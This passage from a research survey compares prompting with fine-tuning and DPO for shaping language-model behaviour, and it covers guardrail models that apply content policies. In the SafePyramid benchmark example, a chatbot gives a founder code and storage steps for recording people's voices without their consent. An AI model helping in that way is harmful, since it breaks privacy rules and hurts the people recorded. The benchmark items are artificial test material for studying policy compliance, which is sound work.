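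In the first turn, URIAL did about as well with Llama-3-70B as with Llama-2-70B. The gap opened because tuning got better, raising the tuned version's score by 1.59 points. URIAL's second-turn score, however, fell from 6.61 to 5.09. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best examples may differ between base models, which would put URIAL at a disadvantage on models that were not available when its examples were chosen.

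The tuned version of Llama-3-70B had its largest leads in coding, mathematics and extracting information from a text, at about 3.5 points each over both turns. Those differences are hard to explain by format alone.

### What makes the prompt work

Some of the effect comes from decoding, the procedure for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. Temperature controls how often the model departs from its most probable token. Lin and colleagues set it to 0, so the model always chooses the most probable token, and their code also penalises repetition. With these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first-turn questions with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The base model's score depended heavily on the temperature, while the tuned version's hardly changed.

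But decoding does not explain all of the improvement. Lin and colleagues used temperature 0 throughout, and Llama 2 7B still improved from 2.90 without examples to 4.33 with URIAL on their five-point scale. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, Zhao and colleagues found that one example raised Mistral-7B-v0.2's win rate from 2.9% to 12.0%.

They also tested every subset of URIAL's three examples, with and without the rules. More examples meant better first-turn scores, but the rules made little difference. Huang, Li and colleagues got a similar result in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024), using 200 of Lin and colleagues' instructions. Llama 2 70B scored 4.83 with the full prompt, 4.79 without the rules and 3.81 without the examples.

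This seems to be only weak evidence against stating an objective in words. The rules in Zhao and colleagues' version of the prompt mainly call for well-structured and comprehensive answers, which the examples already demonstrate, so the rules can't add much.

The rules mattered more when the prompt had no examples. Huang and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B a prompt that only marked where the question ended and the answer began, and then added the rules. The safety score rose from 1.74 to 4.43, while the other five scores rose by 0.12 to 0.69. The average length of the answers did not change. Since URIAL's rules explicitly forbid harmful content, this is reasonable evidence that a base model can act on a description without examples.

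To find out what the model takes from the examples, Zhao and colleagues altered the pairing of questions and answers. These are first-turn scores with URIAL's three examples:

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Questions with each other's answers | 5.04 | 5.69 |
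| Questions with random answers from other subject areas | 4.13 | 3.73 |

The answers alone gave nearly the full benefit, which suggests that the examples help mostly by showing what a good answer looks like. But mismatched answers gave worse results than no examples. A base model continues the pattern in its prompt, so if the sample answers don't match their questions, the next answer may not either. With six examples instead of three, swapping the answers between questions cut Llama-3.1-8B's score to 2.13, from 7.81 with the correct answers. Earlier research on classification found that random labels in the examples did little harm, but that result does not carry over to open-ended answers.

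Adding more good examples soon stops helping. Zhao and colleagues drew examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 instructions and answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. First-turn scores rose up to about 10 to 30 examples and then levelled off, much like the gains from prompting in the CoSA experiments. Selecting examples carefully helped more. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example and kept the best, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61. Two further examples raised it to 7.81. That is still below the tuned version's 8.27, and it is optimistic because they selected the examples by their effect on MT-Bench itself.

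### The same examples as a prompt and as training data

The official tuned models learned from far more data than fits in a prompt, so comparing them with URIAL does not separate the effect of the method from that of the amount of data. Zhao and colleagues therefore used SkillMix examples both in the prompt and as fine-tuning data for the same base model. The fine-tuning sets ranged from just 3 examples to 4,000, while the prompts held up to 50 examples for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and up to 250 for Llama-3.1-8B.

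In the first turn, prompting and instruction tuning were almost equal on Mistral with up to 50 examples. With more examples, tuning kept improving. On Llama, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompt. Prompting is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who has a few dozen good examples and needs a model to answer single questions.

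Tuning clearly beat prompting in the second turn, and improved with more data. Prompting scores got worse as examples were added and fell below those of the base model with no examples. The tuned models had generalised to follow-up questions, since SkillMix, their tuning data, contains none. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the prompted models copied the style of the single-turn examples too closely.

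Adding a few multi-turn examples to the prompt partly fixes this weakness. When Zhao and colleagues kept URIAL's single-turn examples and added three two-turn examples from SkillMix as a separately labelled group, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.71 and Mistral-7B-v0.2's from 5.55 to 6.31. This closed about half of the gap to the official tuned versions. However, the developer has to anticipate the need for such examples, whereas the tuned models did not need them. Controlled studies that vary the preference itself are needed to tell whether tuning also generalises better to new preferences.

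### Knowledge, tools and exact instructions

Prompting does better than tuning on some other tasks. Huang and colleagues compared URIAL-style prompts with Meta's tuned Llama 2 models and with versions they tuned themselves. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13B base model answered 30.2% of questions correctly with the standard URIAL prompt, while Meta's tuned version answered 21.8% correctly. On a test of using software tools, the 70B base model scored 46.9 with URIAL and 57.9 with a variant of it, while the tuned version scored 41.3. However, the tool test used only 100 samples, and the prompted 7B model did slightly worse on it than the tuned version.

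On the knowledge test, the base model with no added prompt scored highest, at 36.3% for the 13B version, so URIAL lowered the score, but by less than tuning did. An answer counted as correct only if the right fact appeared in the first sentence, which penalises a model that gives the fact later. Two URIAL-style prompts gave the 7B model scores of 27.5% and 17.8%, so presentation evidently has a large effect on this measure.

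The result on IFEval is more relevant to stated objectives, because its instructions require answers to have specific features that a program can check. Averaged over its four measures, the 7B base model scored 26.5% with no added prompt, 20.6% with URIAL and 41.5% after Meta's tuning. The 13B model also did worse with URIAL than without it, and the 70B model scored about the same either way. URIAL made these models' answers look more like an assistant's without making the models better at following exact instructions. The examples may have interfered with following instructions, since they show one fixed style whatever the user asks for.

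### General behaviour and new objectives

These experiments mostly measure whether a base model can behave like a general assistant, not whether a model that already follows instructions can adopt a new objective. Zhao and colleagues tried URIAL on a tuned model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and its first-turn score fell from 7.92 to 7.58. But the model already behaved as the prompt described, so there was little to gain. Similar examples might be useful if they demonstrated an unusual preference.

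Han points out that one set of weights could serve many objectives if the developer swapped the examples, but does not test this. An experimenter could easily do so by giving the base model three brief, balanced example answers in one condition and three long, one-sided ones in the other, then checking whether its new answers differed in the same way.

One of Han's cases shows how examples can leave an objective unclear. When a user asked for a brutal, abusive roast, the 13B and 70B models each sometimes refused and sometimes insulted the user. The retrieved examples mixed refusals of offensive requests with ordinary answers to harmless ones, which Han suspects caused the inconsistency. A written rule could have specified which requests to refuse.

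### Newer base models

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed, partly because the studies measure different things. *RIDE* (2025) built prompts from restyled examples and reported that, with these prompts, Mistral-7B-v0.1 beat its tuned version on three datasets. URIAL had also done well with this model and one other older model, so the result is only weak evidence about newer ones.

Other work has questioned the hypothesis itself. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that gains in style and format stopped after about 100 tuning examples, but reasoning kept improving with more. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that a deliberately shallow change to a base model made it safer and less toxic, but left it behind the tuned model in mathematics and factual accuracy. In a small experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model,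 *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that minimal fine-tuning could teach the form of an answer, while reinforcement learning improved the reasoning.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute persists because the hypothesis never specified how good the adapted model has to be. They measure how much information it takes to reach a given score:

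C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

This is the length of the shortest program P that reaches score δ on task T when it has access to a model with weights θ. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, so all three can be compared in bits. No one can compute the true minimum, so the experiments give upper bounds on it.

Without adaptation, the base models SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. In general, prompts such as URIAL gave the shortest programs but modest gains, and higher scores required training data or new weights. On IFEval, the best scores required programs of slightly more than 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes, far more than URIAL's three examples contain.

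After their developers' full tuning, SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B needed much shorter programs. Beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes), extra length hardly improved their scores on either test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and that tuning lets a model reach it with very little further information. That would help explain why a short description works better in a tuned model than in a base model. But the tuning had included training data for both tests, which may account for some of the difference.

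## Spec learning: a written specification compared with training on preferences

Zhao and colleagues used the same examples as a prompt and as training data, and found that tuning did better on follow-up questions. But they were teaching a base model to behave like an assistant in general, whereas a developer with a specific preference, such as brief answers that give both sides, usually starts with a model that is already an assistant. A fair test of whether prompting or fine-tuning generalises better would give both methods the same information. The closest studies either give the two methods unequal information or test something other than preferences.

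### From 20 judgments to a system prompt

In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) turn preference pairs into a written specification. The user supplies a short instruction and about 20 pairs. A language model called the proposer reads the pairs and writes candidate principles that might explain why one response is better. The program groups principles with similar meanings, removes duplicates and checks the rest on other pairs. It then ranks them by how often they apply and how well they predict the preferred response. Another model, the synthesizer, combines the best ones into a system prompt of 150 to 300 words. The model that answers users receives this prompt with every query.

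One of their datasets pairs working Python code with copies that contain inserted bugs. From 20 of these pairs, the method produced a prompt that begins "You are an expert Python developer" and requires consistent variable names, arguments in the right order and keywords without typos. These requirements presumably correspond to the inserted bugs.

The format of the specification mattered. Krishnan and colleagues tried a numbered list and a paragraph in the style of Janus's system messages, both built from the same principles. Averaged over five datasets, with randomly chosen pairs, the paragraph won 70% of comparisons with DPO and the list won 47%. They used the paragraph from then on.

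### Results against DPO

The main test used Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct and seven datasets. The four technical datasets cover mathematics, correct code, secure code and questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. The other three cover psychotherapy responses, common misconceptions (Truthy-DPO) and general helpfulness (HH-RLHF). The DPO version trained on 1,000 pairs per dataset, or 900 for Truthy-DPO, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. All versions answered the same new queries, usually 100 per dataset, and an LLM judge, GLM-5.1, compared the answers. The table gives win rates in per cent.

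| Dataset | Specification against unmodified model | DPO against unmodified model | Specification against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 66 | 71 | 83 |
| Correct code | 71 | 67 | 82 |
| Common misconceptions | 64 | 61 | 80 |
| Mathematics | 78 | 79 | 75 |
| Secure code | 73 | 68 | 73 |
| Psychotherapy | 84 | 81 | 71 |
| General helpfulness | 55 | 70 | 58 |
| Average | 70 | 71 | 75 |

The specification beat DPO on all seven datasets, although the result for general helpfulness could be due to chance. But the two methods did about equally well against the unmodified model. If the specification wins 70% of those comparisons and DPO wins 71%, the logistic formula used for reward models predicts that the specification will beat DPO about 49% of the time, not 75%.

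This pattern can occur if the specification beats DPO mostly on queries where the unmodified model does best of all. The judge's inconsistency is another likely cause. On 13% to 25% of queries, depending on the dataset, its three verdicts were circular. For example, the specification might beat DPO, DPO beat the unmodified model, and the unmodified model beat the specification. Random verdicts would be circular 25% of the time.

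The 75% is also slightly inflated, because for each dataset the table uses whichever of three proposers did best against DPO. With the same proposer for every dataset, the average is 69% to 71%. The comparison with the unmodified model is more useful to a developer deciding whether to train at all, and it suggests that a specification compiled from 20 pairs works about as well as DPO on 1,000 pairs.

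That result favors the specification, but it doesn't show that prompting extracts more from the same information. The proposers are capable models, the largest with a trillion parameters, and they may know what secure code requires before seeing any pairs, knowledge that DPO doesn't draw on. The number of pairs also made little difference. In an earlier test with another judge, the specification's average win rate against DPO was 64% with 10 pairs, 65% with 20 and 62% with 50. Krishnan and colleagues infer that 20 pairs already contain most of what there is to learn. The similar win rates could equally mean that the pairs contribute little and the specification's quality comes mostly from the proposer's general knowledge.

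Two further runs would help separate these explanations. One would compile a specification from the short instruction alone, and the other would use the 20 pairs with their labels reversed. Training DPO on the same 20 pairs would make the comparison with fine-tuning fairer. The test queries came from the same datasets as the pairs, so the results do not show how well either method generalizes to new domains.

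### Narrow domains and mixed ones

Krishnan and colleagues expect specifications to work best in specialised domains with a "dense" preference signal, where a few rules explain most of the judgments. If nearly every rejected program contains a bug, 20 pairs are enough to show the pattern, and it can be described in a paragraph. General helpfulness covers any request a user might make, and the qualities that make a recipe helpful are very different from those that make legal advice helpful. With DPO, a model can learn many such tendencies without anyone having to write them down.

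The results for general helpfulness fit this explanation. The specification's 55% win rate against the unmodified model is within the range of chance, while DPO's 70% is clearly above it. The numbered version of the specification includes a rule to "provide specific food recommendations", which must come from one or two of the 20 pairs and is useless for most other requests.

However, this result comes from one dataset and depends on the judge. When Gemma 4 judged the same comparison, the specification won 29% of the time against DPO, half its win rate with GLM-5.1 as the judge. Mixing several of the narrow datasets under one specification would test the explanation more directly, since the advantage should shrink if the explanation is right.

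In a separate check, Krishnan and colleagues gave a judge the compiled principles, had it count how many each response satisfied, and predicted that people had preferred the response with the higher count. Across five datasets, these predictions were right 80.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the judge without principles. Most of the gain came from secure code, where accuracy rose from 45.0% to 66.7%. On Stack Exchange and common misconceptions, the principles made the judge less accurate. The principles therefore capture part of the preference, but on some datasets they omit things the judge would otherwise have considered.

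All of these figures warrant caution. GLM-5.1 matched the datasets' own labels on only 60% to 75% of the 20 to 40 pairs used to check it, and it produced no usable verdict on about 70% of the psychotherapy comparisons.

Developers can read a written specification, which is an advantage that win rates don't measure. They can easily spot and delete the stray rule about food, whereas the same accident in a DPO model would be hidden in the weights. Krishnan and colleagues warn, though, that developers may mistake readable rules for guarantees. They also think a malicious prompt can override written rules more easily than behaviour trained into the weights, but they did not test this.

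### The same facts in a prompt and in training

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) came closer to giving both methods the same information. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues wrote facts that no model could have learned in pretraining, and either put them in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash or fine-tuned the model on them. They then asked it questions whose answers followed from the facts but were not stated in them.

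One test used an existing dataset of fictional celebrities. The training sentences always put the name before the description, such as "Daphne Barrington" before "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The test gave the description and asked the model to pick the matching name from four celebrities, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model was almost always right with the whole dataset in the prompt, but almost never right after fine-tuning, much worse than guessing.

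This happened because fine-tuning taught the model which names tend to follow descriptions, rather than facts it could use in either direction. The training data included a second group of celebrities whose names sometimes came after the description, and the fine-tuned model always chose names from that group, whatever the description said.

The prompt's advantage was smaller in the other tests. In one, the model learned that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to infer that glon are less dangerous than femp. Another gave it pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance on these inferences, but putting the statements in the prompt worked much better.

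The largest test described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short documents, with invented words for everything. Lampinen and colleagues put only about an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model did worse with longer inputs and the documents repeated many of the facts. The prompt still had a moderate advantage overall. It helped very little when the documents gave only one fact about a category, the larger category it belonged to, and the model had to infer all its other properties.

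In this test, however, fine-tuning alone got some reversals right, probably because other facts supported the answer. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can use the second fact as further evidence that eagles are birds.

Two other results were exceptions. On some tests, including the inferences from two statements, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the larger model's accuracy with the prompt fell considerably. Prompting seems to depend on a capable model and on material similar to what the model already knows.

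Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having a model read the training facts in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the training data. This brought fine-tuning close to the accuracy of prompting on the celebrities, and often above it on the large set of categories. The original data already implied these consequences, but ordinary fine-tuning had not made them available to the model.

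*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) later found that the benefit of the added inferences did not carry over to new bodies of knowledge, so a developer would have to generate new inferences for each. Training the model to reason before answering helped somewhat, but putting the facts in the prompt still worked best for strict reversals.

These experiments all test knowledge, so any conclusion about preferences is an inference. It seems reasonable that a model fine-tuned on pairs about road charging might learn to mention drivers and bus passengers, while a model told to "give both sides" could apply the rule to any dispute. But preferences may behave differently from facts, because every training pair can reinforce a tendency such as brevity, while a fact about Daphne Barrington concerns one person. Zhao and colleagues' results on follow-up questions show that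 tuning does teach general tendencies.

The experiment closest to learning a behaviour was small and used an invented mathematical procedure. The model saw examples of some combinations of rules and had to apply the same rules in new combinations. Prompting generally worked better with few examples, while fine-tuning kept improving with more. This suggests that the amount of data also matters, although Lampinen and colleagues call these results preliminary.

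### Answering from another country's perspective

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) compares prompting and DPO on something closer to a preference. Language models sometimes answer the same question differently in different languages, for example when asked the nationality of a person who has two, where either answer is correct. Manev tried to make Gemma 3 12B Instruct answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian.

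Manev prompted the model to adopt the perspective of a typical person born, raised and living in the relevant country. For DPO, Manev built preference pairs from facts on which the model's answers differed between languages. For example, the German answer might be the chosen response and the English answer the rejected one. Manev used the same pairs for activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as it writes. The vector is the average difference between the activations for the chosen and rejected answers.

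All three methods usually worked on new facts of the same kind. In one version of the test, the share of answers matching the model's German preferences rose from 71% to 79% with the prompt, 75% with steering and 74% with DPO. DPO brought the distribution of answers closer to the target in all nine combinations of language and dataset version, while prompting and steering each did so in eight.

The methods differed much more on everyday situations. Manev wrote 50 multiple-choice questions per language, with help from another language model. In one German question, someone has a dozen empty plastic bottles and can either put them out for recycling or return them to a supermarket machine for the deposit. The table shows how often the model chose the option typical of the target country.

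| Method | Bulgarian (%) | German (%) | Spanish (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 46 | 32 | 20 | 32.7 |
| Prompt | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86.0 |
| Activation steering | 46 | 32 | 22 | 33.3 |
| DPO | 44 | 32 | 22 | 32.7 |

Manev concludes that the prompt gave the model access to a general perspective it already had, while DPO and steering mostly used the narrow set of facts they were tuned on. However, the methods did not get the same information. The prompt includes the country's name and an instruction to rely on what people there consider natural, which is almost exactly what the bottle question tests. The DPO pairs contain answers about citizenship or occupation but do not identify the preferred ones as German. A person who saw only those pairs might not guess what to do with the bottles either.

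DPO also transferred better in the other direction. When Manev used DPO to train on the everyday questions and tested on the facts, the answers moved towards the target in all nine cases, though usually less than with DPO trained on facts. Whether DPO generalises therefore depends partly on how much the training pairs reveal about the broader preference.

The test also lacks a useful control. Every question offers one option typical of an English-speaking country and one typical of the target country, so a model could score well by avoiding the English-speaking country's option. Giving the model the Spanish prompt with the German questions would show whether it was using the culture named in the prompt.

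DPO had the smallest side effects. On ordinary facts that needed no correction, it changed the share of answers matching the target by an average of 0.2 points, compared with 0.4 for prompting and 2.0 for steering. Prompting and DPO were both quite safe by this measure, but steering sometimes did real damage. In one Spanish version, steering made the answers worse for 234 subjects and better for 58.

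### When the models are the same size

A comparison between prompting and fine-tuning can favour one method if the models differ in size. Several earlier studies concluded that prompting with examples generalises better than fine-tuning, but they usually compared a very large prompted model with a small fine-tuned one. In one case, the prompted model had 500 times as many parameters. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, repeated the comparison with models of equal size.

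They used the OPT family of base models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and gave each method 16 labelled examples. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They tested this out of domain on a dataset that detects when models rely on shared words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other.

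With examples from one training dataset, fine-tuning beat prompting on this test by 12 percentage points for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 11 points for the 13-billion model. At 30 billion, prompting led by 2 points. With examples from another dataset, fine-tuning led by 9 and 8 points at the two smaller sizes, and the methods tied at 30 billion. Results were similar for a second model family, Pythia, where fine-tuning led by 6 points at 12 billion parameters.

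Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models can generalise at least as well as prompted ones. They also report that fine-tuning outperformed prompting at 30 billion parameters, but this appears to depend on using the out-of-domain test to choose which saved version of the fine-tuned model to keep. The figures above come from choosing the version on ordinary data, as a developer without such a test would have to do. They found that 50 out-of-domain examples are enough to make the better choice.

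The results varied greatly with the choice of the 16 examples. Most of the prompted models did little better than always giving the most common answer, so fine-tuning was often compared with a prompt that barely worked. OPT models had no instruction tuning and are far weaker than current models. The prompts relied on labelled examples rather than a description of the task, which a specification would give.

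This helps reconcile the study with Lampinen and colleagues' results. Both studies compared the methods on the same model, and both found prompting weakest with smaller models. Prompting had an advantage when a capable model had to combine facts in ways that the training text did not show. Neither result settles the question for preferences. To test that, an experimenter could write a preference, generate pairs that follow it, and give one copy of a model the description and another the pairs. Both copies would then answer questions from a new domain. The next section describes how OpenAI compared models that read a written content policy with classifiers trained on labelled examples.

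### What each method costs

Fine-tuning costs more at the start, and a specification costs a little more with every query. Krishnan and colleagues point out this trade-off but do not measure it. A rough estimate is possible from their settings. If the unit of cost is the computation needed to read one token of a prompt, the number of queries at which the two methods cost the same is

Q = (2 × N × E × L × k) / s

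Here N is the number of preference pairs, each with two responses. E is the number of passes through the data, L is the length of each query and response together, and s is the length of the specification. k is the ratio of the compute used to train on a token to the compute used to read one.

Krishnan and colleagues trained on 1,000 pairs for three passes, with a maximum length of 1,024 tokens. A reasonable assumption for k is 4: one unit to process the token, two to work out the changes to the weights, and one for DPO's frozen copy of the model. A specification of 225 words, the middle of their range, is about 300 tokens. Training then takes as much computation as reading 24.6 million tokens, so Q is about 82,000 queries. For fewer queries than that, the specification takes less computation than training.

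The estimate of Q, 82,000, depends heavily on its assumptions. It falls to 41,000 if the training texts average half the maximum length, or to about 24,000 if the prompt is as long as URIAL's (1,011 tokens). It rises to 820,000 if the provider stores the processed specification and reuses it at a tenth of the cost. The formula leaves out the cost of compiling the specification, which should be small with only 20 pairs.

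Collecting the preference pairs may cost far more than the training. Suppose reading a million tokens costs $0.20 and each human judgment costs $0.50. The training costs about $5, while the 980 additional judgments that DPO needs cost $490. The specification adds $60 per million queries, so the two methods cost the same at about 8.2 million queries. For a developer who already has the judgments, from user feedback for instance, the break-even point is again 82,000 queries.

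These figures apply to each objective separately. A company with 50 customers, each with its own preferences and 10,000 queries, handles 500,000 queries in total, but each customer is still far below 82,000 queries. Under the original assumptions, 50 specifications would need about an eighth of the computation of 50 training runs. If the company chose training, it would also have to repeat it whenever it replaced the underlying model. It could try existing specifications on the new model immediately, although Krishnan and colleagues have not tested whether they would work as well.

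## SafePyramid: guardrail models given new content policies

A shopping website may let a customer buy wine that a company's purchasing system forbids its staff to order. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, use alcohol to show that an action can be acceptable in one setting and a violation in another. A guardrail model that checks purchases for both organisations has to give opposite verdicts on the same order, depending on whose written policy applies.

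This makes content policies a clearer test of in-context specification than most of the objectives covered so far. Judges can disagree about whether an answer is brief or fair enough, and generally better answers tend to score higher on both. A verdict under a clearly worded content policy is right or wrong, although careful readers can disagree about a vague rule. A sense of general quality also doesn't help a model that sees the same text under two opposite policies. CoSA's safety configs work in a similar way, but the models tested with them had to write an answer as well as apply the rules.

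### A written policy or thousands of labels

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight guardrail models called 120b and 20b after their approximate size in billions of parameters. Each model receives a policy and a text, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). A product review site, for example, could write its own policy on reviews that look fake.

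A traditional classifier learns from thousands of texts that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and it "never actually sees the safety policy" behind the labels. It has to infer the policy from what the unsafe texts have in common. If the policy changes, the developer has to retrain the classifier. The choice between giving a model the policy and giving it labelled texts is the same as the choice between a specification and preference pairs in the previous section.

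Models also learn to apply written policies through training. OpenAI first developed the approach in an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, using reinforcement learning to reward the model for matching human experts' judgments under a policy. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI compares these two models with general ones on three tests. In the first, a model receives several policies at once and scores only if its labels are correct under all of them. The other two use public moderation datasets and are scored by F1.

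| Model | Correct under all policies (%) | OpenAI moderation set, 2022 (F1, %) | ToxicChat (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before guardrail training | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, before guardrail training | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

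Guardrail training raised the score by 12 to 14 points on the test with several policies, but by 3 to 4 points on the public datasets. It seems to have helped most when the model had to distinguish between several policies. However, OpenAI does not say whether the policies in the multi-policy test were new to the models, so the gain may come partly from familiarity with them.

None of these models is a traditional classifier. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still perform better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth training for more complex risks. This admission is credible because it counts against OpenAI's own product, but OpenAI gives no figures for how large the difference is or how many labels a classifier needs to match gpt-oss-safeguard.

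OpenAI recommends using a written policy when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, when labelled samples are few, or when speed matters less than a well-explained verdict. Its own systems combine the two methods. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner examines only that. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computation in some launches. By the previous section's estimate, training becomes cheaper than reading a specification each time once there are 82,000 texts to screen, and a large platform screens far more than that.

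A written policy is also easy to share. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI published policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

### One conversation under three policies

The SafePyramid benchmark, by Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, separates the skills needed to apply a policy, which OpenAI's tests do not. It has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The model being tested receives a conversation and a numbered list of rules, and has to return the numbers of all the rules the chatbot broke. On average, the right answer contains between five and seven rules.

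In one conversation, a start-up founder wants to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time. Over ten turns, the chatbot supplies database fields, storage steps and a short piece of code, and keeps advising the user to consult a lawyer.

At Level 0, each rule applies independently of the others. One of the 17 rules for this conversation forbids the chatbot from outlining steps for collecting and storing sensitive voice data automatically without user prompts. The chatbot outlined such steps, so it broke the rule. Another rule, which forbids advice to hide data collection from regulators, covers a related subject, but nothing in the conversation violates it. About half the rules at this level are distractors of this kind.

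Level 1 keeps these rules and adds others that modify them. One exception waives the rule on storage steps if the user mentions children and the chatbot acknowledges the risk. The chatbot must then provide the steps along with a way to verify parents' consent. Here both conditions hold, but the chatbot offered no way to verify consent, so it counts as breaking the exception instead of the original rule.

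Other additions make a rule stricter. At Level 0, the chatbot complied with a rule that any code must come with advice to consult a professional. At Level 1, because the user has a tight deadline, the chatbot must also warn of penalties for using the code without resolving consent. It didn't, so it now breaks the rule.

Level 2 expresses similar rules in the terms of an invented framework, here the "Operational Guidance Containment Protocol". A conversation enters "Contested Standing" when the user claims an exemption from the law and the chatbot has not verified it by a defined procedure. If the chatbot answers the next question, it must state that the exemption needs independent verification. The founder claims a research exemption, and the chatbot replies that such claims need verification. But when the founder next asks for storage steps, the chatbot lists them without mentioning the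 exemption. A model has to learn these terms from the prompt because it can't know them from training, but the underlying concerns, such as consent and false claims of authority, are still familiar.

Four language models wrote and checked the benchmark. For each policy, one model wrote the rules and the other three voted on which rules the chatbot had broken. Human experts reviewed a random sample and agreed with over 90% of the results. Some labels depend on a close reading. For example, one Level 1 rule requires the chatbot to warn that a boss's approval needs independent legal verification. The chatbot said that such claims "need verification" but then supplied the database fields. The benchmark counts this as a violation, though a reasonable person might not.

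### Results by level

The table shows how often each model returned exactly the right set of rules. It includes the ten general models and the only two guardrail models that could return a set of rules.

| Model | Level 0 (%) | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.8 | 30.1 | 10.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
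| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 51.9 | 24.8 | 10.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.4 | 29.6 | 12.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.7 | 20.3 | 6.1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 45.4 | 30.6 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0 | 30.2 | 13.1 |
| Hunyuan HY3 Preview | 39.2 | 31.9 | 11.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

Every model did worse at each successive level, but by different amounts, and skill with single rules is evidently a poor guide to skill with rules that interact. Grok 4.3 was fourth at Level 0 but last among the general models at Level 2. Hunyuan was last of the ten at Level 0 but second at Level 1.

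Part of the fall has a simpler cause, the growing number of rules. The average policy has 16.1 rules at Level 0, 28.7 at Level 1 and 33.0 at Level 2, and a mistake on any one of them prevents an exact match. If GPT-5.5 judged every rule with the same accuracy and its errors were independent, its 54.0% at Level 0 would imply an accuracy of about 96% per rule. It would then match 33% of the policies at Level 1 and 28% at Level 2. Leaving out the conditional rules, which only modify other rules, raises these figures to 44% and 42%. GPT-5.5's actual score at Level 1, 35.3%, is within this range, so the longer list could explain at least half of the fall from Level 0. Its 12.9% at Level 2 is far below the range, so the invented framework causes additional difficulty.

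A second measure gives partial credit. It divides the number of errors, both missed rules and false alarms, by the number of rules that appear in either the model's answer or the correct one. If the chatbot broke rules 3, 4 and 8 and the model returns 3, 4 and 9, the model has made two errors among four rules, or 50%. GPT-5.5's error rate was 10.3% at Level 0, 15.3% at Level 1 and 30.8% at Level 2, so it usually gets most of the answer right, even with an invented framework.

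The benchmark has no human baseline, so the highest score a careful reader could achieve is unknown. Label errors also limit exact matches. If each label independently had a 99% chance of being right, a perfect reader would match every label for 85% of 16-rule policies but only 72% of 33-rule ones.

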